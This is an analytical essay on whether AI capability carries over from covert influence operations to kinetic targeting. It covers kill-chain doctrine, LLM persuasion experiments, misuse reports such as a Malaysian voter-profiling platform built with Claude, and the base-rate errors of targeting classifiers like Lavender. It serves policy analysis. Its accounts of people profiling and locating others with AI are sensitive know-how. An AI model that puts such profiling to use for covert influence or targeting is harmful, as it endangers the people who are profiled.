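# Does AI capability carry over from influence operations to kinetic targeting?

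## What are influence operations and kinetic targeting, and which steps do they share?

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what an audience believes or does, usually with its source hidden. Kinetic targeting is choosing, locating and attacking a person or thing with physical force, such as a missile, a bomb or an armed drone. The two have very different aims and are mostly carried out by different people, but both often start from data about people (who they are, whom they know, what they think, where they go), and AI systems now handle some of that data for both. This overlap raises the question of how much carries over, meaning whether a model, a team or a safeguard that works for one use also works for the other without being rebuilt.

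From here on, "influence operation" means a covert one, which OpenAI defines as a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics by people who hide their identity or intentions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one example, a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, originating in Russia, that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* defines the term more broadly, as any organised attempt to affect an audience or an outcome toward a specific aim, which includes campaigns by advertisers, activists and celebrities.

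The main American manual on targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), defines it as selecting and prioritising targets and "matching the appropriate response to them". A target is a facility, individual, organisation, piece of equipment or virtual entity that performs a function for the adversary. Many targets, such as radar stations, are not people, so much kinetic targeting involves no profiling, which means inferring a person's traits, ties, views or group membership from data. Kinetic targeting overlaps with influence operations mainly when the target is a person or when data about people are used to find the target.

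The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their surroundings with some autonomy, use tools to reach specific goals, and adapt as conditions change. It uses "agentic AI" to mean several such agents that split a task and work on it over longer periods. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, counts a system as an agent for its purposes only if it can make consequential decisions without continuous user input. In practice, the system must choose its own tools and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them.

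A kinetic targeting agent is an AI system that carries out, with some independence, steps in choosing, locating or attacking a physical target. The definition does not specify which steps. The US Department of War announced one example, Agent Network, in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", while the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the project, describes its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

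The software on current Ukrainian attack drones is at the other end of the range. A human operator locks the target, and onboard machine vision steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, according to Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). Agent Network, which sifts intelligence data, and the drone software, which sifts camera frames, both do part of the targeting work but have little in common as engineering. Any claim about what "targeting agents" can do therefore needs to specify which targeting step it covers.

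### The military kill chain

Armed forces have a standard list of those steps, called the kill chain. In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts how the line became an unofficial Air Force slogan. The words "engage" and "assess" were added later. The Joint Chiefs set out the kill chain as follows.

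- Find: sensors or analysts pick up something that might be a target, and staff judge whether to pursue it. They may conclude that it is no target at all, or that they cannot tell yet and must keep looking.
- Fix: they confirm what it is and establish where it is, to the accuracy that the attack requires. They also estimate how long the opportunity will last.
- Track: they keep it under observation. If they lose it, they usually have to fix it again, and sometimes find it again.
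- Target: they check it against the commander's criteria, the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a means of attack and obtain a decision.
- Engage: the order goes to the chosen unit, which acts.
- Assess: they look at what the action did and, if it failed, may recommend another.

These steps can overlap, and one aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can sometimes perform nearly all of them. The kill chain is part of a slower six-phase cycle, in which a commander sets objectives, staff develop targets and compare the available means, the commander approves a list, units act on it, and staff assess the results. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write in the manual that finding, fixing, tracking and assessing rely on intelligence and surveillance, while the target and engage steps rely on people and decisions. Skill at profiling is relevant mostly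 to the steps that rely on intelligence.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes that half from an intelligence agency's side. A specialist called a targeter *finds* a person, account, facility or vehicle of interest by identifying it and building a picture of why it matters. The targeter then *fixes* it by tying it to a place and time precisely enough for further collection or for disruption. This work has been slow and costly, and Anthropic argues that the cost has protected most people more than secrecy has. Plenty of revealing data is free online or cheap to buy, but paying analysts to read and correlate it has been expensive. If that is right, cheaper analysis exposes people to anyone who wants to find them, whether for a missile strike or for any other purpose.

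### The same idea applied to online operations

The kill chain reached the internet through network security. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin from the arms maker Lockheed Martin, adapts the military sequence to break-ins to computer networks. Its version has seven stages, from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives", which typically means stealing data. The paper calls the process a chain because a failure at any stage interrupts all of it, and it aims to help defenders cause such a failure.

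Hutchins then extended the approach to other kinds of abuse, with Ben Nimmo. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, a paper that the Carnegie Endowment published, proposed the Online Operations Kill Chain. It has ten phases:

1. acquiring assets, such as accounts, web domains or an office;
2. disguising them;
3. gathering information;
4. coordinating and planning;
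5. testing a platform's defences;
6. evading detection;
7. indiscriminate engagement, or posting with no effort to reach anyone in particular;
8. targeted engagement with a chosen audience;
9. compromising assets, which means taking over other people's accounts or information;
10. enabling longevity, or surviving a takedown.

One of Nimmo and Hutchins's worked cases is PeaceData, a fake news outlet that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm", ran in 2020. The operators set up encrypted email addresses and a website, and gave fake editors computer-generated faces. They searched social media and job sites for real freelance writers, recruited some, and paid them through PayPal. They shared links in politically sympathetic Facebook groups, and denied everything after they were exposed. Nimmo and Hutchins found no sign that the operators posted at random or broke into any accounts.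 Such gaps are typical, because the model's phases are modular and few operations use them all.

The ten online phases resemble the six military steps less than the shared name suggests. Four of the ten (disguise, testing defences, evasion and longevity) concern staying online despite a platform's efforts to remove the operator, and the military list has no such steps. The online model has no phase for fixing a target in physical space and no separate phase for assessing results. Assessment may be missing only because Nimmo and Hutchins restricted the model to behaviour that investigators can observe or demonstrate with high confidence, and an operator's private review of results is hard to see from outside. They do record, under gathering information, that the Internet Research Agency tracked the size of American social media groups, how often they posted and how many comments they drew.

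They argue only that online operations aimed at humans share steps with one another, since espionage, fraud, trafficking, harassment and political influence all need accounts, addresses and some disguise. They make no such argument about air strikes, though the borrowed term might suggest one. The shared origin in military planning explains the vocabulary, but it is very little evidence of who can carry out which kind of operation.

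### Lethal and non-lethal effects in one planning cycle

Armed forces already plan influence operations and physical attacks together, which is evidence that the two are related. Under the American manual, staff study a target's weak points, then consider every available means of acting on it, lethal or non-lethal. The Joint Chiefs warn against treating non-lethal means as a fallback for when a strike is not allowed. Staff record a target's location, its size and how well hardened it is. They also record "cognitive" characteristics, similar to those an advertiser might study: how a person reasons, what motivates them, whom they listen to, and how someone might influence their decisions.

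Other American military sources agree. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* treats destruction as one option on a spectrum that also includes influence operations, electronic warfare and cyberspace operations. A Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on joint fires urges commanders to "get beyond physical destruction thinking". According to The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial summary of the doctrine, the find-to-assess sequence applies "equally" to non-kinetic means such as information operations.

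The Joint Chiefs describe an operation in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan in September 2003. While intelligence staff established a target's habits, other teams broadcast radio messages and put up posters to keep friendly civilians out of the area. On the night of 16 September, an AC-130 gunship attacked and killed eight people whom the task force counted as enemy. Civil affairs teams then brought aid packages and medical help to win over the population. One plan covered all of this work, but different teams did each job, and the messaging was a public warning, unlike the covert campaigns that OpenAI bans.

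Even in doctrine, the overlap has limits. The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* points out that the joint cycle is built around threats, so it has no proper place for non-lethal work on friendly and neutral people, whom many influence operations address. NATO's *AJP-3.9* is broader and allows a target to be any person or group on whom a lethal or non-lethal capability can produce physical or psychological effects, including effects on attitudes. The United States entered a reservation because it preferred its own narrower definition. In *Integrating Lethal and Nonlethal Effects* (2017), Salas, a US Air Force major, complained that targeting in practice had developed around physical effects and that its methods had not caught up with newer capabilities.

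Influence operations and kinetic targeting share a cycle for choosing among tools and keeping the people who use them from interfering with each other. Sharing this procedure does not imply that someone who can do one kind of work can do the other.

### The steps side by side

The steps in the two chains do not match exactly, so the table breaks both activities into seven simpler tasks. The verdicts are judgements based on the doctrine and cases above, and the "similar" rows are the most debatable.

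| Step | Influence operation | Kinetic targeting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Public posts, group statistics, registries, sometimes stolen files | The same online material, plus imagery, intercepted signals and informants | Same for online material; strikes add sensors that few influence operators have |
| Profiling | What does this audience believe, and what might move it? | Who is this, and what does he or she do for the adversary? | Similar: both infer traits from traces, but they need different traits |
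| Selecting targets | Usually a group, sometimes a journalist or politician; some operators skip the step | A particular person or object, which staff check against objectives, law and restrictions | Similar in ranking by usefulness; different in the proof required |
| Locating | A platform, a language, perhaps a region | An exact position at a given time, kept up to date | Different |
| Coordinating | Sharing out personas, topics and posting times | Sequencing sensors, weapons, airspace and approvals | Similar: both divide and time work, but a clash between aircraft can kill |
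| Delivering the effect | Text, images, adverts, private messages | Guiding and releasing a weapon | Different |
| Measuring the effect | Views and replies at once; changed minds after weeks or months, if ever | Impact and damage first, wider consequences later | Different at first; similar for long-run effects |

Account linkage, or working out which accounts on different platforms belong to one person, is the clearest example of a task that serves both influence operations and kinetic targeting. Anthropic places it in the "find" part of a targeter's work because linked accounts give a fuller profile of someone and a better idea of their routine. An influence operator could use the same analysis, unchanged, to learn what that person says to colleagues on one site and to friends on another.

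Kinetic targeting needs a more precise location than an influence operation does. Someone who wants to persuade voters can reach them through a hashtag or a Facebook group without knowing where they are. Even when location helps, a rough position is enough. Anthropic's best model placed photographs with a median error of 37 kilometres, which would let a propagandist pick the right regional grievance but would be useless for aiming a weapon. An estimate that rough could still narrow a search, so the difference is one of degree at the "find" stage and becomes absolute only near the end of the chain. A strike also needs a current location because people move, while a person's politics usually change little in a week.

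Mistakes are also more dangerous in kinetic targeting, where a profiling error can kill a bystander. Influence operators can make errors just as large with little consequence. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, posted a blog about European politics on a forum devoted to the civil service in Pakistan, and another, Doppelganger, sometimes answered posts about sport or fashion with remarks on the war in Ukraine. Nimmo and Hutchins call this approach "post and pray". It wastes effort and probably persuades nobody, but the operator loses almost nothing and can keep posting.

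Influence operators can also try again. When Meta blocked Doppelganger's first set of imitation news sites, the operation created hundreds of new domains. When Spamouflage, a Chinese network, lost one of its personas on Twitter, it brought the persona back under the same name and picture and announced that this was its new account. Armed forces also repeat attacks, and the Joint Chiefs allow for a second strike after a confirmed miss. But a second strike can't help someone the first one killed by mistake, which is one reason why so much of the "target" step consists of checks.

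These contrasts hold for typical cases. An influence operation that tries to co-opt a particular journalist must identify the right person, though it doesn't need to locate them to the metre. A strike on a power station needs no profiling and hardly any tracking, because the building doesn't move. The two activities are most similar when a military or intelligence service is looking for individuals through what they and their friends post online.

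Influence operations and kinetic targeting also differ in how useful a model is when it can do only some of the steps. Influence operations are modular, so a model that only writes posts or only sorts audiences is already useful to an operator. A strike requires every step, so a model that is very good at finding people does not by itself give a small group the means to attack them. Anthropic notes that access to materials and manufacturing equipment remains a constraint on weapons. But a state that already owns drones may lack only better ways to find and fix targets, so the same skill can pose quite different risks depending on what its user already has.

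### Four things "capability generalises" can mean

Arguments on this subject often conflate different claims. In *Irregular Warfare, Part Two*, an opinion essay from the US National Defense University, Garcia and Giordano (2026) argue that AI-driven influence campaigns should receive the seriousness and resources so far reserved for kinetic threats. They may well be right, but their argument is about importance and would hold even if the two activities had no skills in common. The claim that capability generalises from influence to targeting could mean any of four things, each of which needs its own evidence.

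They could mean that the two tasks share steps. This is a claim about the work, not about any AI model, so doctrine and case studies are the right evidence. In the comparison above, both tasks involve collecting online data and linking accounts. Profiling, selection and coordination overlap in part, while precise location and delivery are not shared.

Carryover could mean that models good at influence operations are also good at kinetic targeting. A table of tasks cannot show this, because two tasks can look alike to a person and make different demands on a model. That would take scores for the same models on both kinds of task. Even then, the scores could rise together without one skill improving the other, because newer models tend to improve at many things at once. A stronger test would be to train a model on one task and see whether it improves on the other. The choice of steps also matters,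 because writing a persuasive message and linking two accounts are both language problems, and doing them well is little evidence that a model can write software that steers a drone.

The claim may instead be that organisations take tools, data or staff from one activity and use them in the other. Evidence on this comes from contracts, indictments, job histories and the accounts that AI companies ban. Russian military intelligence ran a hack-and-leak operation against the Clinton campaign in 2016 under false names such as DCLeaks, and Nimmo and Hutchins record that two of its cyber units coordinated through the military chain of command. This case shows that a military organisation can run an influence operation, but not whether the same officers or software ever helped to choose something to bomb. An organisation might also reuse its analysts without involving an AI model.

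Finally, the claim may be that safeguards and safety tests built for one use also work for the other. The main safeguards are refusals, where a model's training leads it to decline a request, and misuse filters, which are separate classifiers that detect or block forbidden requests. The only good evidence comes from running the same safeguard or test on both uses. Overlap between the tasks does not show that safeguards carry over, and it can make safeguarding harder. Where both uses share a step, such as collecting public posts, a filter that blocked it would hinder journalists and market researchers as well as propagandists and targeters. Where the steps differ, a filter that looks for fake personas would not detect flight-control code. Anthropic has added classifiers specifically for surveillance and conventional weapons work.

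## How much does knowing the audience matter to persuasion?

Profiling is the most obvious skill that influence operations and kinetic targeting share. If influence operations succeed mainly because their operators know the audience well, a model or team that persuades people is probably good at profiling, which might help it find targets. If they succeed for other reasons, success at persuasion is weak evidence of targeting ability. Researchers can test how much knowing the audience matters by giving an AI system personal data about some people but not others, then comparing how much it changes each group's opinions.

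### Personalisation compared with training and prompting

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind, which consisted of three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

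The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's first rating, and their reasons for it, to the model's instructions. In the second, they trained models on earlier conversations together with the participants' attitudes and nine demographic and political facts, such as age and party. In the third, they gave the same personal data to a reward model, a second AI system that predicts which of several possible replies will persuade best.

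On average, personal data added 0.43 percentage points of persuasion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of using it added more than one point. The average version of the AI moved people by 9.4 points, more than 20 times the average gain from personal data. Most of the other changes that Hackenburg and colleagues studied had a larger effect.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
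|---|---|
| Personal data, average of three methods | 0.43 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times more computing power in a model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue from facts, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Reward model added to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |

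The number of checkable claims the model made best explained these gains. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so personal data added roughly as much as one and a half extra claims. Two of the eight strategies tested depend on understanding the listener. Moral reframing presents a proposal in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's experiences. Both worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

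Later work supports the view that volume matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with elite competitive debaters who had researched the issues for about eight hours each. The AI was more persuasive by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, open questions or their partner's values did no better than those who relied on facts.

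Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive, though. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reused the fact-based instruction from the *Science* experiments and found that it helped Claude and Grok slightly but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. This weakens the case for prompting, but it doesn't support profiling, because they did not test personal data.

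### The GPT-4 debates and their correction

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) is the study people most often cite for the power of personalisation. In it, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned each participant a side and gave some opponents six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

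When GPT-4 had six personal facts about a participant, the odds that the participant would end up closer to GPT-4's view were 81.2 per cent higher than the equivalent odds for a human opponent who had no such facts. But this comparison changes both the opponent and the information. Without the facts, GPT-4 still raised the odds by 21.9 per cent, though the estimate is so uncertain that the true difference could be zero. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the facts themselves account for a rise of about 49 per cent. Human debaters got no detectable benefit from the same facts.

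Salvi and colleagues first reported a statistically significant difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data, at p = 0.04. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) attributes that value to a calculation error and corrects it to 0.07. The plausible range for the effect runs from a 2.9 per cent fall in the odds to a 127.6 per cent rise, and the correction states that this comparison cannot establish that personalisation gives GPT-4 an additional advantage. The larger figure, 81.2 per cent, still circulates as evidence of that advantage. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

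After the correction, the two studies may not conflict. The debates had only about 150 people in each of the two GPT-4 groups, while the *Science* experiments had tens of thousands of participants. If the true benefit is small, a trial the size of the debates will usually miss it, and will exaggerate it when it does find one. The studies also use different measures, and a change in odds on a five-point scale does not convert directly into points on a 100-point scale.

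If personal data did help more in the debates, the format may explain why. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. A model that can make 30 claims will probably include one that appeals to the listener, so personal data helps more when the model can make only two. The participants were also arguing assigned positions, so their messages revealed little about what they thought. In the *Science* experiments, people spoke for themselves, and a model without a profile could learn about them from the conversation. Both explanations are guesses, and testing them would require a trial that varied both message length and personal data.

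Most influence operations publish short posts and articles and hold few long conversations, so tailoring messages to the audience could matter more for them than it did in the *Science* experiments.

### Tailoring the message and choosing the audience

Evidence on tailored one-way messages is limited and mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly tested personalisation. Two experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared generic appeals for donations with appeals tailored to the reader's demographic group and appeals tailored to the wrong group. The correctly tailored appeals raised more money than the generic ones in only one of the experiments, while the wrongly tailored appeals did worse than the generic ones in both. An operator with unreliable profiles of its audience might therefore do better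 with generic messages.

All of these trials test what to say to people the researchers have already chosen. An operator can also use profiles to choose whom to address, and they may be more useful for that. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions. Conversations with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, although most of the change in opinion came from people who had not. Someone who wants signatures, donations or a crowd would therefore benefit from finding sympathisers first.

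The same experiments found no correlation between how much a method changed opinions and how much it changed behaviour. The comparison covered only 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and eight strategies in the second, so it could have missed a moderate link. Still, the lack of a correlation is a reason not to assume that the 0.43-point result for opinions also holds for behaviour.

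Choosing an audience is more like kinetic targeting than tailoring a message is, because choosing an audience and kinetic targeting both start by sorting people. But the sorting can be much cruder in an influence operation, because mistakes do the operator so little harm.

### Reach outside a survey

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk to the AI, but influence operators usually have to get attention some other way. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks, and randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone)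 whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. The covert effect was small mainly because the assistant had few opportunities to argue. It raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users in the covert group never encountered the subject. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

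Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used AI to bring a summary from their usual chatbot, so that the new assistant would have information about their preferences. They did this in all three groups, so the trial can't show whether the information helped. It does show that an assistant can fail to persuade users even with some information about them and weeks of access to them.

The trial imitates a company that secretly steers its own customers. An outside operator with fake accounts has a harder job, because nobody has chosen to talk to those accounts. Persuasion also fades. In a follow-up with participants five to ten months after the debater experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

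### Profiles in two commercial systems

Companies sell audience profiling anyway. Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm. In *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Benson describe it as a company aligned with the Chinese state that collects data, builds "precision profiles" and spreads AI-driven propaganda. The documents show profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other Americans. The company disputes this account of its work, and there is no public evidence that it used the American profiles in a campaign or that they made any campaign more persuasive.

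The survey experiments are a poor guide to the value of the profiles, which describe named and mostly prominent people. Changing one legislator's vote in Congress could be worth more than shifting thousands of people's opinions by half a point. Knowing a particular person may matter a great deal when the aim is to recruit, lobby or embarrass that person, and none of the trials above measured this.

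A platform aimed at Malaysia covered a much larger population. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) traces it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to clients. The operators used Claude to build a system that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies from census data, electoral data and millions of voter records. It looked for tensions over race, religion and royalty. The platform also ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, and produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. In their own documents, the operators called it a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

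That label is marketing. The platform's dashboards counted likes and views, many of them from its own fake accounts, and clients could set how many artificial views a target should get. One request was for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. These counts don't show whether any voters in the 222 constituencies changed their minds, or whether the profiling contributed.

Anthropic uses the Breakout Scale to judge how far an operation spread. Ben Nimmo, who co-wrote the Online Operations Kill Chain, devised the scale for the Brookings Institution. In the first of its six categories, the content stays within one community on one platform. Higher categories require it to appear on more platforms, reach real communities outside the operator's network, or get into established media, and the highest require broad public attention or an effect on policy. Because the scale measures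 spread and public consequences, an operation can rank fairly high without persuading anyone.

Anthropic put the Malaysian platform in Category Two because its material appeared on several platforms but showed no sign of reaching real communities. Of the nine influence operations in the report, Anthropic placed one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. It left the ninth, a group writing for Russian state media, unrated. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement.

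These ratings probably understate what such operations can achieve. Anthropic sees them while they are still writing their material, and it banned several before they could build an audience. It can't see the content once it leaves Claude, so it depends on outside research to learn what happened next. Anthropic also picked the nine cases because they were notable or new, so they are not a representative sample.

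Even so, the ratings do not suggest that detailed profiling leads to reach. The one Category Four operation, which promoted Russian interests in the Central African Republic, spread because it had a radio station that broadcast its material every day. An operation linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, collected posts from more than 500 social media channels and compiled psychological dossiers on dozens of people inside Iran, but it reached only Category Two. Nine cases can't settle the question, but like the experiments, they suggest that getting a message in front of people is harder, and matters more, than adapting it to them.

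### What persuasive success implies about targeting

If personal data add so little, a model's score on a persuasion test is weak evidence that it can profile people, and even weaker evidence that it can find them. In the *Science* experiments, the gap in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o was about eight times the average gain from personal data. When a new model persuades better than the last one, it is therefore more likely that it makes more claims or that its training has changed than that it is better at profiling people. Tests of whether a model can link a person's accounts or work out where a photo was taken measure the relevant skills directly.

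An organisation's record is just as hard to interpret. An influence operation may succeed because it has a radio station or an advertising budget, even if nobody on its staff could identify a particular person from scattered data. It may also have excellent analysts and fail because it has no audience. The Malaysian platform's low rating, for example, is based on its distribution and doesn't measure the quality of its voter data.

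A weakness of this argument is that the *Science* experiments gave models only modest profiles, with at most a few demographic and political facts, an opinion rating and a written explanation. A dossier with years of messages, purchases and contacts might improve persuasion much more, in which case persuasive success would be better evidence of profiling skill. Nobody has run a large trial with data that rich, partly because it would be hard to do ethically.

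Even if profiles never helped to persuade anyone, they may be useful for finding people, depending on what they contain. A summary of religious tensions in a constituency identifies no one. But the operation that produced the dossiers on people inside Iran sorted its targets by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history, and that information would help anyone trying to find a particular dissident. Even if a platform removes the operation's fake accounts, the operators still have the files and can sell them or pass them on.

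## How reliable is profiling when it chooses people to strike?

Suppose a government runs an AI classifier on the data of all 1,000,000 people in a population to find the members of an armed group, and 2 per cent of the population belongs to the group. This share is called the base rate. The classifier catches 90 per cent of the 20,000 members, or 18,000 people. It correctly clears 95 per cent of the 980,000 non-members but wrongly flags the other 5 per cent, or 49,000 people. It therefore flags 67,000 people in total, and its precision (the share of those flagged who are members) is 27 per cent.

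This list would be useful to an advertiser. Names picked at random would be right 2 per cent of the time, so the classifier does about 13 times better than chance, and its 49,000 mistakes would only waste some adverts. If the same list were used for strikes, those 49,000 people, 73 per cent of everyone on it, would be targeted by mistake.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of members that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags, then:

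precision = *bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is small, precision depends far more on *f* than on *s*. A classifier that caught every member but still wrongly flagged 5 per cent of non-members would have a precision of only 29 per cent. To reach 90 per cent precision while catching nine members in ten, it could wrongly flag only about 0.2 per cent of non-members. Precision also depends on the share of members in the population. If that share were 20 per cent, about 82 per cent of the people flagged by the original classifier would be members. Precision in a group of known suspects is therefore a poor guide to how the same software will perform on a whole city.

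### Lavender and other Israeli systems

The best-known system of this kind is Lavender, which the Israeli military has reportedly used in Gaza to identify people to assassinate. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in the Israeli sister publications +972 and Local Call, and Fortune (2024) summarised his account.

Lavender scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, according to a technical and legal analysis by Human Rights Watch. Officers choose the score above which a person can become a target. Human Rights Watch had no access to the software, so it inferred the method from press reports and material by two Israeli officers. One of them, the head of AI at the signals intelligence agency Unit 8200, gave a presentation in February 2023 about a tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said was first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights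 Watch believes that this tool is either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning. Its training data contain some people whom the military suspects of belonging to a militant group, and far more who have no label. The algorithm finds features that the suspects have in common, then looks for the same features in the rest of the population. Nobody has confirmed that the unlabelled people are civilians, and the suspects may not all be members, so the training data can't directly show how often the tool is wrong.

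The other officer, Yossi Sariel, who headed Unit 8200, described a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book. Features that could raise a person's score included their social connections, membership of a chat group with a suspect, and repeated changes of phone or address. Marketing firms also infer people's traits from their contacts and habits, and they accept that many of their guesses will be wrong. A militant's cousin or plumber might share a chat group with him. On 13 October 2023, Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza within 24 hours, after which a change of address was very weak evidence that someone was a militant. If Lavender still gave weight to that feature, it would have produced more false alarms when the military was using it most. Human Rights Watch could not establish which features Lavender uses.

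At one stage, Lavender had marked 37,000 people as potential targets, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. Abraham reported that the army put the error rate at about 10 per cent, after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had no real link to an armed group.

A 10 per cent error rate among the people on a list means a precision of 90 per cent, far better than the 27 per cent in the example. (If Lavender had instead flagged 10 per cent of all non-members, it would have marked about 200,000 of Gaza's roughly two million people.) Precision of 90 per cent is possible with rich data and a high threshold. But the military has not published the test, and the result depends on what the checkers accepted as proof of membership and applies only to the threshold they tested. When officers lower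 the threshold to get more targets, they add people with weaker links to the group, and the error rate usually rises.

The human checks that followed were very short. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human". At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Longreads (2024) quotes Abraham's finding that officers normally used the time only to confirm that the target was male. In the worked example, even if half of the wrongly flagged people were women and all the members were men, this check would raise precision only from 27 to 42 per cent. The gain would be smaller if the classifier had already learned to flag mostly men.

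The Israeli military disputes Abraham's account. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and acknowledged only a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said such systems are tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. The denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which the officer described software that uses machine learning to rate people. But the presentation doesn't show how officers used the ratings once the war began, and Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used any of these tools.

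The claim that the software only starts an analyst's work would be a good defence if the analysts really did the rest. Suppose that analysts in the worked example investigate all 67,000 flagged people, and that their check is as accurate as the classifier but its errors are independent of the classifier's. They would keep 16,200 members and 2,450 others on the list. Precision would rise from 27 to 87 per cent, but about one name in eight would still be wrong.

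In practice, the software's mistakes and the analyst's are likely to be related. An analyst who reads the same chat records that produced a high score may well draw the same false conclusion, and Human Rights Watch cites studies in which people kept trusting automated outputs despite contradictory information. Proper checks also take a lot of time. Spending an hour on each of Lavender's 37,000 names would occupy 18 or 19 full-time analysts for a year, which would remove much of the time saving that makes the software attractive.

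After putting a name on the list, the military has to find the person. According to press reports, another tool, Where's Daddy?, tracks the phones of people marked as targets and alerts operators when they enter a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has such a tool, and argues that phone data are not accurate enough to establish where a particular person is, partly because people in a war zone often change phones. If 90 per cent of the names on a list were correct, and the right person were carrying the phone 90 per cent of the time, only 81 per cent of the alerts would point to a member who was there.

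Another tool estimates how many civilians remain in each of 620 blocks of Gaza, using phone signals among other data. When Israel cut off electricity and fuel, people could not easily charge their phones, so a crowded block might have looked empty. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data online that appeared to come from this system and that the military had apparently published by mistake. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. A separate system, The Gospel, generates lists of buildings to attack, including the homes of suspected militants.

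Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that such algorithms "feed into one another" and that each adds its own flaws. A strike that relies on a wrong name, a borrowed phone and an outdated census can kill the wrong people even if each error is fairly uncommon. An influence operator rarely depends on so many inferences being right at once.

### Project Maven in Somalia

Lavender sorts people using data about their lives. In its early years, Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI targeting programme, instead used computer vision to detect vehicles and people in drone footage and other imagery. Google, its first big technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir took its place.

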